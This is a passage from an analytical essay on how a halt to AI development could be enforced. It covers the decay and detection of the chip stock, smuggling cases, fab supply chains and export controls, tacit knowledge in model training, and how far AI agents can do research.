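| Permanent failures per year | Half left after | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | 1% left after |
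|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 74% | 54% | 151 years |
| 9% | 7 years | 39% | 15% | 49 years |
| 20% | 3 years | 11% | 1% | 21 years |

Even 1% of 40 million is 400,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed the Olmo team reported, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order, in about eight days. Somebody would have to gather these chips in one place and keep the network and cooling running, but chip decay alone would take decades to make such a run impossible.

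Repairs would slow the decline. If half of the faulty chips in the 9% case were returned to service, the stock would take about 15 years to halve. Technicians can move fans, power supplies and cables from failed servers to working ones, and ordinary manufacturers would still make many of these parts. The memory is harder to replace because the factory seals it into the same package as the processor.

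Lighter use would probably also make chips last longer. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), George Ostrouchov and colleagues analysed failures among 18,688 Nvidia chips over about six years at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They found that reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat. An owner could run chips at lower power to keep them cooler, or keep most of them switched off as replacements for those that fail.

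Ageing would have the opposite effect. If the failure rate started at 9% and rose by one percentage point a year, only 23% of the chips would be left after ten years, and the stock would fall to 1% after about 21 years instead of 49. A fault common to many chips could also cause sudden losses. Titan's engineers had to rework its chip assemblies or circuit boards three times during the machine's life. Nobody yet knows how H100s behave at the age of ten, because Nvidia began selling them in 2022. Most of the stock is even newer, and if sales in 2026 grew as assumed above, nearly nine tenths of all the computing power ever sold would be less than two years old.

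### How to find chips

The search for existing chips can start with sales records. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership combines Nvidia's revenue with analysts' estimates of what each large customer bought. This works reasonably well because four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A government could track chips much better by requiring serial numbers and delivery addresses. But a sales record may show only where a chip went first, and Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. He expects existing chips to be considerably harder to track than new ones, which come from only a few factories.

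Large data centres are visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates describes how researchers find them through news reports, building permits and satellite images. They look for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They then estimate the cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, and from that, how much power the computers can draw. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

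The number of chips then follows from the power:

Chips = power for computing equipment / (rated power per chip × overhead)

The overhead covers the rest of the servers and the network. With an overhead of 1.74, a 100-megawatt site could run about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each. Misreading the equipment often leads to errors. Researchers once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for its size, because they mistook one kind of cooling unit for another. Epoch AI believes its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

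This method works less well for smaller sites and unusual buildings. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI also says its searches may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. At Colossus 2's efficiency, a site just below that size would hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about a month. Less efficient chips are easier to spot because they need more power for the same computing capacity. Horinger uses about two and a half times as much electricity per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2.

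Electricity companies could report unusual demand, and inspectors could then visit the site to check for AI chips. Under an international agreement, each country would also have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips. Barnett expects military data centres to be a particular obstacle, though the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He suggests that, as a last resort, countries that don't trust electronic monitoring could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm this.

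Future chips could help prove their location. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because the network may be busy. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Barnett argues that a lasting restraint would need a check that is always on, resists tampering and disables the chip if the check fails. That would be practical for new designs, but finding most chips already in use would still require a physical search.

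### What smuggling shows

Smuggling into China gives some idea of how well determined buyers can avoid the American export controls. The estimates use very different methods:

| Estimate | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 chips sent to China in 2024 (Grunewald and Fist) | Combining evidence from reported cases and the market | A very wide range of possible totals |
| More than $1 billion of chips from April to July 2025 (*Financial Times*) | Sales contracts, company filings and sources in the trade | Covers only part of one year |
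| More than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia in 2024–25 (Epoch AI) | Comparing the two countries' trade figures | Trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons |

For the last estimate, Epoch AI compared the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded importing from Malaysia with the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded exporting to China. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 80,000 chips. The three estimates may count some of the same chips, so they shouldn't be added together.

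C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of government records and trade data for chips diverted to China. It counted only chips named in the documents and believes the true number is almost certainly higher. The group also examined Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI summarises, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Smuggling could explain this gap, but the gap does not show where the missing chips went.

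Prosecutors have described some of the methods. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China, using a Florida company that called itself an estate agent but had no property business. The next month it announced that Alan Hao Hsu, who ran a company in Texas, had pleaded guilty in a case involving exports or attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors said workers in that network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

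The largest case came in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder. They accused the group of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in South-East Asia, with many going on to China. The group allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors. If so, inspectors need to check that the machines work and match their serial numbers, not just count them. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that smuggled technology also goes to Russia.

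Epoch AI considers it unlikely that smuggling amounts to the millions of chips China would need to catch up with American companies. But 100,000 H100s, less than 1% of the stock at the end of 2025, would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A country far behind in total computing power can therefore still have enough untracked chips to break a limit on training.

### Small clusters and gaming cards

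Most of the world's AI chips are in places that a determined government could probably find, but small clusters are much harder to find. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers that draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, roughly as much as seven electric kettles, and no satellite could pick them out in an office building. One draft treaty would allow unmonitored clusters up to about that size. Dividing 1% of a stock of 40 million chips into groups of 16 would create 25,000 clusters.

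There are even more consumer graphics cards, which people buy mainly for computer games. Epoch AI's figures cover only dedicated AI chips, but Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, estimated that manufacturers shipped about 35 million desktop graphics cards in 2024. Most are weak, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, from 2022, has about a third of an H100's speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Shops sold these cards worldwide, so there is often no useful record of who has one now.

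Gaming cards are better suited to running models than to training large ones. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for a four-bit copy of the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, but holding Kimi K3 would take about 65 cards. Connections between gaming cards run at roughly a fourteenth of the speed of the links between H100s in one server, so the cards would spend much of a large training run waiting for data. Better methods for training across scattered machines would make gaming cards and small clusters more useful.

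Barnett suggests limiting the total memory in an unmonitored cluster, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic produced by training spread across many sites, although skilled operators might disguise it. He also proposes restricting direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would keep future chips where inspectors can find them, but to find the chips that small buyers already own, inspectors would have to rely largely on old invoices, informants and owners who come forward.

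## Chip factories: whether new supply can be withheld

New AI chips are easier to control than chips already sold, because nearly all of them come from a few factories. Since 2022, the United States has relied on this to try to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them out of China. China still produces few AI chips, but it is learning to make some of the equipment it can't buy.

### From a design to a finished chip

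Nvidia designs AI chips and pays other companies to make them. A few suppliers dominate each step:

| Step | Main suppliers | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 31%, 30% and 13% (2024) |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 71%, 7% and 5% (third quarter of 2025) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Micron, Samsung | 62%, 21% and 17% (second quarter of 2025) |
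| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE and Amkor | Mostly TSMC |

The shares for software and fabrication come from the research firm TrendForce, and those for memory from Counterpoint Research. These shares will have changed since, especially in memory. The fabrication figures cover contract manufacturing of both old and new chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has a larger share of the newest chips than these figures show.

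Engineers use design software to arrange a chip's transistors, 80 billion in an H100, and to check the design before manufacturing. In May 2025 the American government told the three main suppliers of this software to stop selling it to China, then lifted the ban in early July as part of a trade deal.

A lithography machine prints the design by shining light onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. To produce EUV light, a laser hits tens of thousands of drops of molten tin every second. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors, which the German company Carl Zeiss makes. According to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions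 are unlikely this decade*, each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 million to $300 million. The newspaper puts the output of ASML, a Dutch company, at about 70 a year. Nikon and Canon, which used to lead the lithography market, never managed to build an EUV machine for sale.

The fab repeats the printing many times, adding or etching away thin layers of material between exposures. Processing a wafer takes about three months. Names such as "7 nm" once described the size of a transistor part but are now only labels, and newer processes have smaller numbers.

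High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Packaging is the last step, in which a company mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on one base.

### Why drawings are not enough

Someone who stole the complete design of an H100 would still need a fab that could make it with few defects. The simplest model of yield, the share of chips that work, assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

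Yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

AI chips suffer most because they are so large:

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an H100 (8.14 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |

Real AI chips have higher yields than this because designers include spare sections and switch off faulty ones. Still, a newcomer could make phone chips reasonably well and get very few working AI chips from the same production line.

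Engineers reduce defects by tracing each kind to its cause, such as a worn part or contamination, and changing the process. They record much of what they learn in a recipe that sets the temperature, gas flow and timing of every step. But a recipe tuned on one machine may fail on another of the same model. Intel therefore adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new fab duplicated the original even in details that nobody had shown to matter. Such a detail could be necessary without anyone knowing it, as the impurity in Fogbank was.

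Fabs also depend on outside specialists. Japan's Lasertec has long been the only seller of machines that use EUV light to inspect EUV masks, the plates that carry the pattern. ASML's engineers maintain its machines at customers' sites, and Tom's Hardware's *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools* puts ASML's 2023 service revenue at about $6 billion. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that yields at Chinese fabs would fall within 12 to 18 months without this maintenance.

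That is only a forecast. The nearest precedent is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese company that was preparing to mass-produce memory chips when the United States restricted sales to it in 2018. American engineers left the plant and the project stalled. The plant was new, so an experienced fab would probably cope better.

### Moving a fab to Arizona

TSMC's plant in Arizona shows how long it takes to move this knowledge even when its owner wants to move it. TSMC announced the project in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. It also trained hundreds of American recruits at its Taiwanese fabs. Mass production began in the last quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor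 challenges* (2026).

Bloomberg reported that October that early yields at TSMC's Arizona plant were about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The figure came from a TSMC executive, and outsiders can't check it because the company doesn't publish its yields. But the plant made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, which would have been difficult with poor yields.

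| Arizona fab | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In mass production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Equipment due from late 2026, mass production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Site preparation under way |

The equipment dates come from Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC seems to be getting faster with practice. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports that TSMC now needs four or five quarters to set up a fab abroad, down from about six, and that the second Arizona fab will start mass production a year ahead of the original plan.

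TSMC's Arizona plant still depends on Taiwan. 何 (2026) notes in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* that some AI chips made in Arizona have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, and that the plant brought in only about NT$40 billion of TSMC's NT$1.2 trillion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Moving a process that already worked in Taiwan took more than four years, even with the original engineers, the same suppliers and plenty of money, so a rival without TSMC's help would have a much harder job.

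### The rules against China

Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most capable AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment rules applied to fabs making processors with three-dimensional transistors at 16 nm or below, or the denser kinds of memory, and Americans needed a licence to help those fabs. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules in 2023, and the Dutch rules covered the best DUV machines. In December 2024 the United States added 24 types of equipment, three software tools and HBM to its controls (Capacity Media, *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*).

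The latest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that it controls rented computing power as well as shipments. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 H100s. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies.

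An American rule now requires fabs and packaging companies to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless the government has approved or authorised the designer. The rule addresses a known gap that had let Huawei build up a large stock of TSMC-made processors ordered by another Chinese company. It also formally removed an earlier control on exporting closed model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce.

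Congress may soon go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that leaders of both houses had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad.
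- The MATCH Act would restrict most of the DUV machines that China can still buy, and the United States could impose this on foreign companies if their governments did not agree.

An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The current text would require ASML to get American permission first. The Dutch government has rejected the bill as a violation of its sovereignty.

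### What China has built

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has made up for its lack of EUV machines by exposing each layer several times with DUV light. This takes extra masks and etching steps, which raise the cost and create more chances for defects. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, examined a Huawei phone processor made with SMIC's newest process, N+3. They found that N+3 packs transistors about as densely as N6, which TSMC introduced in 2020. Tom's Hardware gives the figures as 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC and 107.7 million for TSMC. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* separately found that N+3 still falls well short of commercial 5 nm processes.

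Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that only about 40% of the advanced chips made this way in China work, compared with the usual 80%. It also quotes an analyst who thinks Chinese fabs cannot shrink their chips further with their current tools.

Outsiders disagree about how much SMIC can make. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below at the end of 2025. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, put China's total at about 20,000 in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one or two years.

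Most of the AI chips go to Huawei, which sells them as Ascend. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. By Huawei's own specifications, each has about half the speed of an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, so the total would be around 380,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a little over 1% of worldwide AI chip sales in 2026 if sales keep growing at their recent rate.

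Memory now limits Huawei more than processors do. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With only Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* offers a more optimistic estimate, that Chinese manufacturers could supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. But CXMT, the main Chinese producer, depends on American and Japanese equipment.

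Chinese companies have also begun to make DUV machines. CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026) cites a report of plans to make five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Local production is still small compared with the number of DUV machines Chinese fabs already have, which one estimate puts at 340 or more.

China is further from making its own EUV machines. *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, by Jacobs, summarises a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. The team, which included former ASML engineers, used parts from older machines bought second-hand. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The official target for a working chip was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, the machine might not run reliably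 in a factory. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told The Korea Herald that China was unlikely to have a machine for mass production within the next decade.

In October 2026, a Chinese start-up displayed an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares it with sources that ASML and its suppliers tested between 2007 and 2012. The start-up did not switch the device on at the exhibition, so nobody could verify the figure.

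### Do the controls work?

The case for the controls is strongest at the steps that are hardest to copy. China has gone seven years without buying an EUV machine and, as far as is publicly known, has not made a chip with one of its own. Its AI chip production also suffers from low yields and scarce memory. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in December 2025 that Huawei's weakness was evidence that the controls were working. It calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Even *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an industry expert who names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

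Critics reply that the controls give Chinese companies customers they would not otherwise have. Local suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from under 10% in 2021 to over 25% in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from 68.1% in early 2023. SMIC attributed most of the latest growth to supporting parts such as power-management chips, so the increase is weaker evidence about AI processors than it might seem.

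Chinese companies have also stocked up on chipmaking tools before further restrictions, raising China's share of ASML's equipment sales from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. The Hindustan Times article argues that a wider ban would cut the income that pays for Western toolmakers' research. If ASML could no longer service the machines it has sold in China, local rivals might hire its staff and take the machines apart.

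Both sides are probably right, over different periods. The controls have clearly reduced the number of AI chips China can make today, and have also made it more profitable to develop substitutes. But China was already spending heavily on chip independence before 2022, so nobody can tell how much of its progress the controls caused. Substitutes matter more for a restraint that has to last decades than for one meant to keep a government a few years ahead.

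### If the advanced fabs stopped

A ban on AI chips alone would destroy very little knowledge, because the same fabs would go on making phone and computer processors. Suppose instead that every fab in the world stopped making processors at 7 nm and below, and that HBM production stopped too, while fabs for older chips kept working. Nobody has tried this, so the estimates in this table are rough guesses:

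| Length of stop | People | Equipment and suppliers | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Most still of working age, many in other jobs | Stored machines need repair, and some suppliers have closed | 1–3 years |
| 10 years | Many senior engineers have retired | Few companies can still make EUV parts | 3–7 years |
| 20 years | Engineers who were 40 are now 60 | Few EUV machines can be repaired | Perhaps 10 years or more with EUV, much less with DUV |

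Some of the conditions that led to earlier losses of know-how would apply. Few companies hold the knowledge, they keep it secret, and their staff would lose practice. Suppliers are the greatest weakness, because a company that makes mirrors or lasers for EUV machines would have no other customer for them. But fabs keep far better records than the makers of Fogbank did, and many people would still want the chips.

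Aircraft manufacturing gives a very rough idea of how quickly advanced fabs might lose production experience. Benkard found that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month. At that rate, fabs would have about 9% left after five years, and by the usual learning curve, their first new chips would take a little over twice as much labour. That would be affordable for a product as valuable as an AI chip, but the calculation leaves out missing suppliers and damaged machines.

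Older chip production would preserve much of the other knowledge. A 28 nm fab needs DUV lithography, etching, clean rooms and engineers who can trace defects. These are a good start for making AI chips, since Nvidia's A100 used a TSMC 7 nm process that did not need EUV. SMIC began mass production at 14 nm in 2019 and shipped its first 7 nm chips about two years later, with foreign equipment and some former TSMC engineers. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, so it would be well placed to restart AI chip production.

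Japan is trying to return to making the most advanced processors, which its companies had largely stopped doing by around 2010. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022, licensed a 2 nm process from IBM, bought an EUV machine from ASML and announced a working test transistor in July 2025. It plans to begin mass production in 2027. Even if Rapidus succeeds, it will have learned from companies that never stopped. After a twenty-year worldwide halt, there would be no active EUV chipmakers to learn from.

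### Watching the factories

Inspectors could monitor new chips during production, which is no longer possible for chips already in private hands. A standard wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of an H100, so counting wafers gives an upper limit on production. Each H100 also needs five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and has to pass through a packaging plant, so someone diverting large numbers of chips would have to falsify several companies' records. However, counting does not reveal the final buyer. TSMC, for example, made processors for Huawei without knowing it.

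This advantage would weaken if more countries could make the chips and some of them refused inspections. China is the most likely to do both. Huawei's output is small, but at the Olmo run's efficiency, the chips it makes in one year could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in little more than a week. Each new supplier of DUV machines or HBM would also make it harder to stop a fab by cutting off its supplies. Barnett rates losing track of new production as difficult to reverse, but not almost impossible.

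A simpler way to make chips would make new supply harder to withhold, because small factories could then replace the huge ones that inspectors know about. Barnett thinks this is unlikely in the near future because new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. Canon already sells a machine that stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of printing it with light, and says it uses much less power than existing lithography. So far the machine has not replaced EUV for making advanced processors, and a fab that used it would still need most of the other equipment, materials and skills.

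## Skilled people: what they carry that files do not

Training a model, like running a fab, depends on people who can tell what has gone wrong. Papers, manuals and software now hold much of what these people know, and AI systems can do a growing share of the engineering. Judgement is harder to pass on, especially judgement about which results to trust and when to change course.

### A run that kept going wrong

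Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, trained a model with 32 billion weights in the summer of 2025 and published its mistakes along with the result. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how one researcher kept the run going while mostly working on other projects. Google supplied the chips, so it had a reason to make the work look easy.

The Marin team scaled up a recipe that had worked for a model with 8 billion weights. The error fell as expected, but it repeatedly spiked and then recovered. When the team posted a graph of the spikes, some people said the run was doomed, while others whom the team trusted said privately that it was probably fine.

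As the spikes got worse, the Marin team limited the size of each adjustment to the weights, then skipped suspicious steps on a tip from a researcher outside the team, then switched to a different method of calculating the adjustments. None of this worked for long. After 80,000 steps, the team changed the model itself by adding QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers a transformer uses to relate words to one another. The spikes disappeared, and the run recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

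Other developers had written that QK-Norm helped to prevent spikes. The Marin team knew this and had considered using it from the start, but left it out because the smaller model and a trial with 70 billion weights had been stable without it. The team later put this misjudgment down partly to "hubris".

In the last stage, the team found two faults in the data. Questions from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had got into the training text. The team had already corrected the program that prepared this text, but the cluster still held an older copy. The leaked questions were in a different format from the standard test, which seems to have made the model's score worse instead of better. The other fault was in the formula for shuffling the text:

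Position in the data = (a × step + b) mod N

N is the number of items, and "mod N" means returning to the start after reaching the end. If a and N have no common factor, the program reads every item exactly once. But if a is very small, the program reads neighbouring items close together, so the model may get long stretches of similar text. The team suspected a problem when the training error moved to a new level while the error on separate test text stayed the same. They changed the formula, replaced the mathematics data and redid the last 1.07 trillion tokens of training, a sixth of the finished run. The GSM8K score rose from 55% to 69%.

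### What papers leave out

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide based on training a model with 3 billion weights, describes similar trouble. Some changes that looked promising in small experiments did not help at full scale. The team also had to restart training after a trillion tokens because of a bug in how the program divided its calculations among the chips.

Reasoning alone is a poor guide to choosing data. Scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal training text. Automatic tests also miss some faults. The staff training one model discovered, by chatting with unfinished versions of it, that their program had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) from its training examples. Lewis Tunstall, one of the staff, says in his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most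 of the decisions that mattered never get into the final paper.

Experience at one scale may not be enough at the next. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software as GPT-4. *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking training runs, adds that a rare fault in adding numbers produced wrong results without warning, and that staff needed a great deal of work to find it.

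### How tacit is the skill?

Estimates of how many people have this skill seem to conflict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model "with a giant dollar amount of compute". But Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough chips could now carry out the main training stage of a model like Llama 3, whose paper lists 559 authors. OpenAI staff said in 2025 that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4.

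Both views can be right, because repeating a known result takes much less judgement than going beyond it. A team that copies Llama 3 already knows the design works at full size. But a team building something larger has to decide which results from its small experiments to trust, and a mistake may waste months of computing time.

Developers are writing down more of this skill. The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"* describes a free manual of nearly 100 pages on running large clusters, based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips. Developers also rely more on calculation to judge how a recipe will scale. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, Liang (2026) reports that Marin published a forecast of the final error before training a model of 129 billion weights, and that the run did slightly better than the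 forecast. A team can use a forecast to notice that something is wrong, but the staff still have to find the cause.

Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than teams that train one a year. A long halt would deprive teams of this practice, and the manuals would preserve only part of what they learn from it.

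### DeepSeek, xAI and Llama 4

If frontier training depended mainly on tacit knowledge, newcomers should struggle and experienced teams should keep succeeding. Three cases from 2024 and 2025 do not fit that pattern well:

| | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | xAI's Grok 3 | Meta's Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | December 2024 and January 2025 | February 2025 | April 2025 |
| Developer's record | Founded in 2023 | Founded in 2023 | Three earlier generations of Llama |
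| Main cluster | 2,048 H800s | About 100,000 H100s | More than 100,000 H100s, according to Meta |
| Outcome | Close to the best American models | Close to the best models | Well below expectations |

DeepSeek had more experience than its founding date suggests. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the American export controls and had run large clusters for years. DeepSeek could also read other developers' papers and may have trained its models on American models' answers. But it did not depend on people trained abroad. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

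xAI, now called SpaceXAI, hired people who already had the skill. Its 12 founders included former staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and it had enough money to build one of the world's largest clusters within months. Its success therefore says little about whether beginners can learn from papers, but it does show that a small group can take the skill to a new company.

Meta had money, chips and experience, but the version of Llama 4 that people could download came 32nd in a ranking based on users' votes, where a customised version had come second. Meta never released the largest model. It may have lost too many skilled people. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that 11 of the 14 people who wrote the first LLaMA paper had left. SemiAnalysis put more of the blame on poor data, a mid-training change in how the largest model assigned tokens to its experts, and weak leadership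 in choosing between competing research ideas. Meta was also under pressure to respond quickly to DeepSeek.

Meta then offered some researchers pay worth more than $100 million, and by October 2026 it was claiming to have the best American open model. It had recovered in about 18 months, while DeepSeek and xAI had each taken 18 months to two years to get close to the frontier. Three cases are too few to establish a typical delay. All three companies could also hire experienced people and read recent papers, which would be much harder after a twenty-year halt.

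### What AI systems can do for researchers

AI systems now do part of this work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, which people still supervised.

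OpenAI said in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol does not mention this. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's measurements, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

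Kirgis and colleagues tested research ability more directly. They took questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model access, and additional chips for experiments. They searched the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

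The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents dropped these ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again, and they left more than half of their model usage budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

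The agents therefore had much of the engineering skill but lacked judgement about how much a small experiment can prove, which Marin's staff also struggled with. The study is small, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. AI systems may not need this judgement to speed up progress if much of the work at frontier companies consists of improving a score that a program can measure.

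### Skill that does not retire

When an engineer retires, their skill may be lost unless a colleague has learned it. A model's weights can preserve a skill, even if nobody has put it into words, for as long as someone has a copy and can run it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in one philosopher's sense, meaning rules that affect what a system does without being written down anywhere in it. On that view, copying a model's weights copies some tacit knowledge without making it explicit.

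Models can also help people write down what they know. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer unspoken rules from experts' decisions and help pass them on to novices. Because a model can learn from what experts do, it may capture knowledge they couldn't explain in a filmed interview.

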